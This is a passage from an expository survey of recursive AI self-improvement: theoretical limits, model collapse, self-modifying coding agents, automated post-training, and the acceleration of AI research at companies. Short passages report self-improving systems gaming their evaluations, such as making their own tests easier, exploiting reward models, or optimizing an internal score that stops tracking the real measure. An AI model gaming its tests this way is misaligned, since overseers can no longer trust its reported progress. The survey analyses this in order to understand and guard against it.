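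Yampolskiy concludes from this that self-improvement would bring little new knowledge in practice. But a rewrite could make a chess program much faster while adding almost nothing to its complexity. The bound also does not apply to von Neumann's mutations, because random changes add bits that the first program does not determine.

### What internal revision cannot add

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies which problems a self-improving agent can solve in principle. Let A be an outside resource, such as a database or a teacher that answers questions. C(A) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can solve, given unlimited time and memory. Lu assumes that the agent's entire state, including the part that makes improvements, is data that a program with access to A can update. Under this assumption, any problem the agent eventually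 solves by revising itself already belongs to C(A).

An agent that rewrites its own code cannot solve Turing's halting problem in general. A fixed program can simulate the agent's whole history by storing its code as data, carrying out each rewrite and running whichever solver results. If the agent always reached the right answer, so would this program, but Turing proved that no program can solve the problem for every input.

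Lu points out that this puts no limit on practical improvement. C(A) ignores speed, so a 1980s home computer with unlimited extra memory could in principle solve every problem that the most advanced AI could solve without outside help. In one of Lu's examples, an agent keeps adding answers to a table, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever while C(A) stays the same.

A new outside resource can enlarge the set even if the agent's code does not change, because the agent can forward questions to the resource, but fixed, finite training data cannot enlarge the set, because a programmer could have written the same data into the original program.

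Yampolskiy attempts a stronger proof. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. But this argument counts anything a program could become able to do as something it can already do. In that sense, a student who has never studied calculus "can" already do it, yet learning it is still an improvement. The argument also ignores any information the program receives along the way.

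### Three passed tests and two rival rules

Lu's other main result concerns when an agent that learns a rule by asking a teacher questions can do without the teacher. To be certain of its rule, the agent must know that every rule consistent with the answers so far would give the same answers to all future questions.

In Lu's example, the questions are whole numbers, and only their last three binary digits matter. The hidden rule adds up some of those digits and gives 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. There are eight possible rules, one for each choice of digits. The correct rule adds the ones and twos digits, while a rival rule uses only the fours digit.

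| Number | Fours digit | Twos digit | Ones digit | Correct rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rival passes the tests on 3, 5 and 6. The answer for 3 eliminates four of the eight rules and the answer for 5 eliminates two more, but the answer for 6 eliminates none, because under every possible rule it follows from the other two. This is because adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 column by column, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives the digits of 6. If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, only the correct rule remains, and the agent can answer for any number without the teacher.

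This certainty depends on knowing in advance that only three digits matter. Lu proves that no procedure can supply this kind of information for every program. Suppose one candidate rule always answers 0, and another answers 1 to the number t if a program X stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise. A complete list of tests would have to include a number on which the rules differ, if there is one. Applying the second rule to that list would therefore reveal whether X ever stops, which no program can determine for every X.

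The result does not show that certification is usually difficult. In the three-digit example, the necessary proof is easy. If the designer knows that any two candidate rules differ somewhere, the agent can search until it finds, for each pair, a test that separates them.

An agent can also accept a low error rate. In one of Lu's experiments, 99 percent of questions came from a narrow range and 1 percent from the full range. Agents that used a statistical test could drop the teacher in 91 percent of trials, with an average error of about 0.3 percent. Agents that waited for the incoming questions to determine the rule exactly succeeded in only 5 percent of trials, because informative questions were rare. Agents that already knew which questions to ask succeeded every time.

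### Models that train on their own output

Lu's agents have a teacher who is always right, but a model whose only teacher is an earlier version of itself can accumulate mistakes. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models trained this way lose diversity, starting with rare cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes collapse to three kinds of error: finite samples omit some information, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best model available.

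Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, isolates the first kind. A model that learned its own output distribution perfectly would stay exactly the same. If it learns from N samples instead, some diversity disappears. Let D be the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ. When each new model reproduces the frequencies in its sample,

average D after one round = (1 − 1/N) × D

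If N is 100, about 37 percent of the original diversity remains on average after 100 rounds, while if N is a million, the same loss takes a million rounds. Rare outputs are the most likely to be lost. An output with a 1 percent probability has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and if it is absent, no later model in the loop can recover it. Real networks don't simply reproduce their samples, and Zenil presents the calculation as a way to isolate one mechanism, not to simulate real training.

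Outside data can bring the model back toward the distribution of that data. If outside data makes up a share α of the training mixture and the model learns that mixture perfectly, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the outside data by 1 − α. With a share of 10 percent, about 12 percent of the gap remains after 20 rounds.

The gap can close even if the outside share tends to zero, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. If the shares are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the gap eventually closes completely. If they are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains forever, because only the first list has an infinite sum. An earlier version of Zenil's paper claimed that collapse follows whenever the outside share tends to zero, and the current version corrects this. In practice, sampling adds new errors in every round, so a shrinking share may still be too small to correct them.

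Other work finds that collapse depends on what developers do with the original data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model if each generation's output completely replaces the real data, but that keeping even 1 percent of real data changes this result. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on how good the first model is and how the sample size changes.

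Checking the output also helps. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which synthetic data that had passed a check were much more useful than unchecked data, and sometimes more useful than the full human-written set. Although the model wrote all the outputs, the checker adds information by choosing which to keep.

### Zenil's case for explicit models

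Zenil argues that open-ended self-improvement requires more than matching patterns in data. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 could come from doubling, which makes the next number 8, or from adding 1, then 2, then 3, which makes it 7. Generating more sequences from the rule one prefers cannot show which rule is right.

Zenil calls the missing ability "symbolic model synthesis". A system with this ability builds explicit candidate explanations, such as programs, equations or causal models, and tests their predictions against something it does not control. A neural network could do this, but adding a symbolic module that only restated what the network had already learned would not be enough. In Zenil's experiments with small artificial environments, a system that learned from its own evidence became perfectly consistent with that evidence but did no better on outside tests. Systems that received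 independently verified observations kept improving.

The mathematics of self-imitation does not cover an AI agent that times the code it writes, sends its proofs to a checker or learns from a laboratory experiment. Zenil accepts that such agents are not closed loops. The wider claim, that sustained discovery across many fields needs explicit models or independent tests, is a hypothesis, and Zenil says a system that made such discoveries without either would count against it.

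### Schaul's conditions for learning in a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, is more optimistic about closed systems. Nothing enters or leaves the system. An observer outside it measures the agent's performance but cannot pass on the results, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward. Schaul argues that the agent can master any skill under three conditions:

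- Feedback: the internal signal is informative enough and continues to agree with what the observer wants.
- Coverage: the agent keeps generating experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent has enough memory and computing power.

Good feedback does not guarantee coverage. Even a judge that always picks the better of two answers is no help if the agent never produces the better one.

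In Schaul's example, the observer of a system wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2024. The system contains an agent, a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a list of lemmas that starts empty. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It can also add its own statements to the list of lemmas and use them to break harder problems into parts. Over time it might prove more of the collection, and eventually the Riemann hypothesis.

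The agent can improve by proving theorems, even though in one sense it gains no information because the axioms already imply everything it will prove. Finding proofs takes work, and each useful lemma makes later proofs easier.

Schaul and Zenil appear to disagree partly because they use "closed" differently. Schaul places the proof checker inside the closed system, while Zenil calls any system with a sound proof checker open. Both accept that a system with a sound checker can improve, because the agent cannot make a false proof valid by believing it.

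Schaul argues for the paper's conclusion but does not prove it. The feedback condition is very demanding, and Schaul judged that no existing method of training language models met it. Predicting the next token is not close enough to what users want, human ratings have to come from outside the system, and an agent can exploit a model trained to imitate those ratings. Schaul proposes using many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule, because a reliable score is easier to design for a narrow task. Something inside the system would still have to judge which games are worth playing.

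### Systems that keep receiving outside help

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that none of the theoretical limits they discuss bounds what AI systems could achieve by improving themselves under human direction. The reasons differ by theorem. Mahoney's chain gains about 20 bits of complexity in a million steps, whereas a gigabyte of new data could add up to eight billion bits to a system's complexity. Lu's class already includes every problem that a system can solve in principle, and more computing power can let the system solve more of them in practice. A model that imitates itself lacks correction, which outside tests supply.

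Physical limits do apply to these systems. Yampolskiy notes that the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity restrict how fast any computer can run and how much it can store, but accepts that existing machines are nowhere near those limits. Some tasks also leave no room for improvement. Programs can already play checkers perfectly, so greater intelligence would not improve their results. Neither point gives a useful estimate of how far AI could progress in programming or science. (Models of growth rates address the separate question of how soon research or computing power might become a bottleneck.)

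A system could also become less open over time. Zenil warns that if it takes over the design of its own tests, it may seem to improve only because it has made the tests easier to pass. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out the minimum amount of outside information a self-improving system needs to keep making real progress.

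## Self-improving systems built without a theory

Engineers have built self-improving systems without settling how much outside information such systems need. Most of those from 2025 and 2026 work by trial and error. A language model proposes a change, a test measures the result, and the system builds on the versions that look promising.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs that a Gödel machine requires with scores on programming tests. They think most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven to help. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

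The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it. The model's weights stay frozen. The agent can rewrite the surrounding code, which contains the model's instructions, its tools and the steps it follows. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each round then has four steps:

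1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
3. The system tries the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

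The fourth step protects one property, the ability to make further changes. Von Neumann's machine could lose a similar ability, since a mutation in the wrong place made its offspring sterile. The procedure does not protect any other property that the tests don't measure.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which involves changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

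| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the model swapped for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the model swapped for o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

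The best agents had gained features that a human engineer might add. They could view a file a few lines at a time, replace a single phrase, and make several attempts at a task before another model chose the best one. These features also helped with other language models and on the benchmark the system had not used, although features developed on Polyglot helped only a little on SWE-bench.

A winning score can be partly luck, and statistical acceptance rules address this problem. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 percent on both.

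Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested two versions of the system with parts removed. In one, the first agent wrote every modification, so agents that had become better at coding never modified anything. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system outscored both versions on each benchmark. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents and would have been discarded by a system that kept only improvements.

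The first of these comparisons is evidence of recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that agents which got better at coding also got better at improving agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had assumed this would happen, since an agent modifies itself by writing code. But the recursion was limited, because the agents could not change the language model, the method of choosing parents or the rules of the archive.

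### Hyperagents, Huxley and the Red Queen

Later versions loosened some of these limits. In the original system, a fixed, hand-written procedure produced the instructions for each self-modification. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite that procedure too and extends the method to tasks other than coding.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine changed how the system chooses parents. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants, so this version rates each agent by the results of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this rating as a way to approximate the Gödel machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the rating's true value could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate the rating from the descendants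 it has produced so far, so the theorem does not guarantee that any particular change will help.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. In one experiment, agents wrote research papers, and the share that a panel of reviewers accepted rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent. A higher acceptance rate could mean better papers or papers better suited to the reviewers. To guard against the second possibility, the system decides which evaluator is better by comparing their judgements with a fixed set of reliable ones that it has kept aside. It also tests new reviewers on machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, which produced a reviewer equally strict with human and machine authors.

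### Four rounds of training without human intervention

None of these systems change the language model's weights. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that changes them. It carries out post-training, the further training that makes a general model good at particular tasks. The model was a 30-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron, and the task came from a public logic-puzzle competition.

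People prepared and checked the base model, the data pipeline, and the code for training and evaluation, then did not intervene for four rounds, which took several weeks. In each round, eight identical AI agents started from the same materials. One repeated the standard training to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of data. A separate planning agent then used their results to rewrite the search plan for the next round. An earlier design, in which specialized agents passed work to one another, had failed because unnoticed differences built up along with the intended changes.

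The system had an internal score that it could calculate itself, and it also looked up its score on the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Human-written training recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Adjust basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine the changes that worked | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raise the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
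| 4 | Look for changes that also help on the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents found ways to do much better on equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's main weakness. The internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. When one agent gave equation puzzles less weight in training, its internal score on them fell without lowering its leaderboard score. The planner concluded that the internal score was no longer a good guide, and for round 4 it asked for changes that might lower that score but raise the leaderboard score.

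Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence, but the discovery was more limited than that suggests. The planner worked under rules it could not edit, which already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. It worked out where the internal score had failed and what to try instead, but people had decided which measure to trust, and without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best round.

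The final model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026, with a score just below the best human entry's 0.87. The result comes from one campaign, and the last gain, of one point, is small enough to be partly chance. Every round started from the original model rather than from one improved in an earlier round. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but have no human results for comparison. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported better results than earlier automatic methods on four much smaller models. On one of them, its coding score came close to that of the version the model's developer had trained.

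### Where self-improvement works best

Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training depended on a test that the agents could not pass by persuasion. Chen and colleagues find the same dependence throughout the papers they surveyed. They rank evaluators from the most reliable, formal proof checkers, to the least, a model's evaluation of its own work, and observe that self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is most reliable. Training on self-generated answers works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the results, and gets worse where no such check exists.

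The survey gives literary translation as an example of a task with no such check. Across nine models and seven language pairs, revising a draft mostly improved its fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. An influential earlier study found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Most newer systems therefore add an outside check, such as running code or looking up facts.

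Only 60 of the 1,250 papers, or about 5 percent, concern foundations, limits and safety. Another 393 concern improvement while a system is in use, 340 improvement through training, 318 better evaluators and 139 automated research. The exact shares depend on the search terms Chen and colleagues used, and the survey can't cover work that companies don't publish. Even so, only a small share of published work is about what would survive a long series of changes.

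### Self-improvement inside AI companies

The most advanced work happens inside companies, where people and AI systems improve the next model together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own case in the essay *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Chen and colleagues also cite the essay as reporting that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the new code by May 2026 and that deciding which problems matter was still a bottleneck.

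That bottleneck may be easing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions by people and by Claude. Models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. The paper also cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026.

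METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure AI's effect on the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is a benchmark index that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but is very uncertain.

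Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the removed material. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This extrapolation rests on about one year of faster progress and assumes that whatever caused the speedup will continue.

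Anthropic's safeguards rely on thresholds and judgement instead of certificates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

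Economists can model the speed of this process without describing a mind. Their equations treat intelligence as a score and leave out the system's goals. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In these models, if ideas got harder to find too quickly, even full automation of research would not produce the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

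The basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Progress accelerates by itself if

s + p × q > 1

- s is the direct effect of better algorithms on further discoveries. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the rate of discovery changes by s percent, leaving aside any help from AI. A value below 1 means that each further percentage gain is harder to find.
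- p is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient.
- q is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable.

Suppose s is 0.4, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, so the total, s + pq, is 0.8. If algorithms become 10 percent more efficient, the efficiency that discoveries add each month rises by about 8 percent. Because the base is now 10 percent larger, percentage growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful for research and q rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1. The same 10 percent gain then raises the rate of discovery by about 11 percent, and percentage growth speeds up.

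The total can also fall back below 1. If software already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, no researcher can do more than double its speed. AI may therefore bring rapid progress on the parts of training it can improve, until the other parts limit further progress.

### The estimate for 2026

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1.

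The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates suggest both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. To keep progress steady, research effort must then grow by 1 percent for every 1 percent gain in efficiency.

The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

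Only the third, the effect of capability on research effort, lacks a good measurement, but the other two determine how large it has to be. If 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 percent, a full point must raise it by about 15 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required research productivity to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet self-sustaining, although they seem to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold estimate is too high.

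The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. In one of the listed estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent. But if companies have recently increased their research effort much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's spending on coding models suggests, the threshold would rise again. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point.

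METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed does not contradict this estimate. Anthropic's pace can rise partly because its computing power and staff are growing, and AI can speed up research without each speed-up leading to another.

An acceleration might also be narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, many of which are easy to test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined both easily tested abilities and ones that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research needs this kind of judgement, a lack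 of it could eventually slow the loop as well.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI could supply a great deal of research labour, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the improvement of algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for research, and L is research labour, including work by AI systems. F combines K and L into total research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects how much harder or easier ideas become to find, and λ allows for effort wasted when many researchers work at once.

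If labour can easily replace computing power, perhaps because better researchers choose better experiments, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If it can't, extra labour soon achieves nothing, and growth is explosive only when φ alone is greater than 1. For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, their sum is 1.3, so algorithms improve explosively in the first case but not in the second.

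Whitfill and Wu estimated which case is closer to the truth from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour and computing power can easily replace each other and below 1 if they can't. They got two conflicting answers:

- Counting all research computing power alike, the elasticity is 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee.
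- Counting only experiments close to the size of the largest current models, the elasticity is −0.10. These experiments became more expensive compared with wages, because the largest models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

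Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. They had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction had stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed a lot.

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that gets more AI research out of the same computing power from progress that lets AI take over tasks only people could do. If research needs every kind of task, greater efficiency can't make up for too little progress in taking over human tasks.

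AI companies could settle some of these questions by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.
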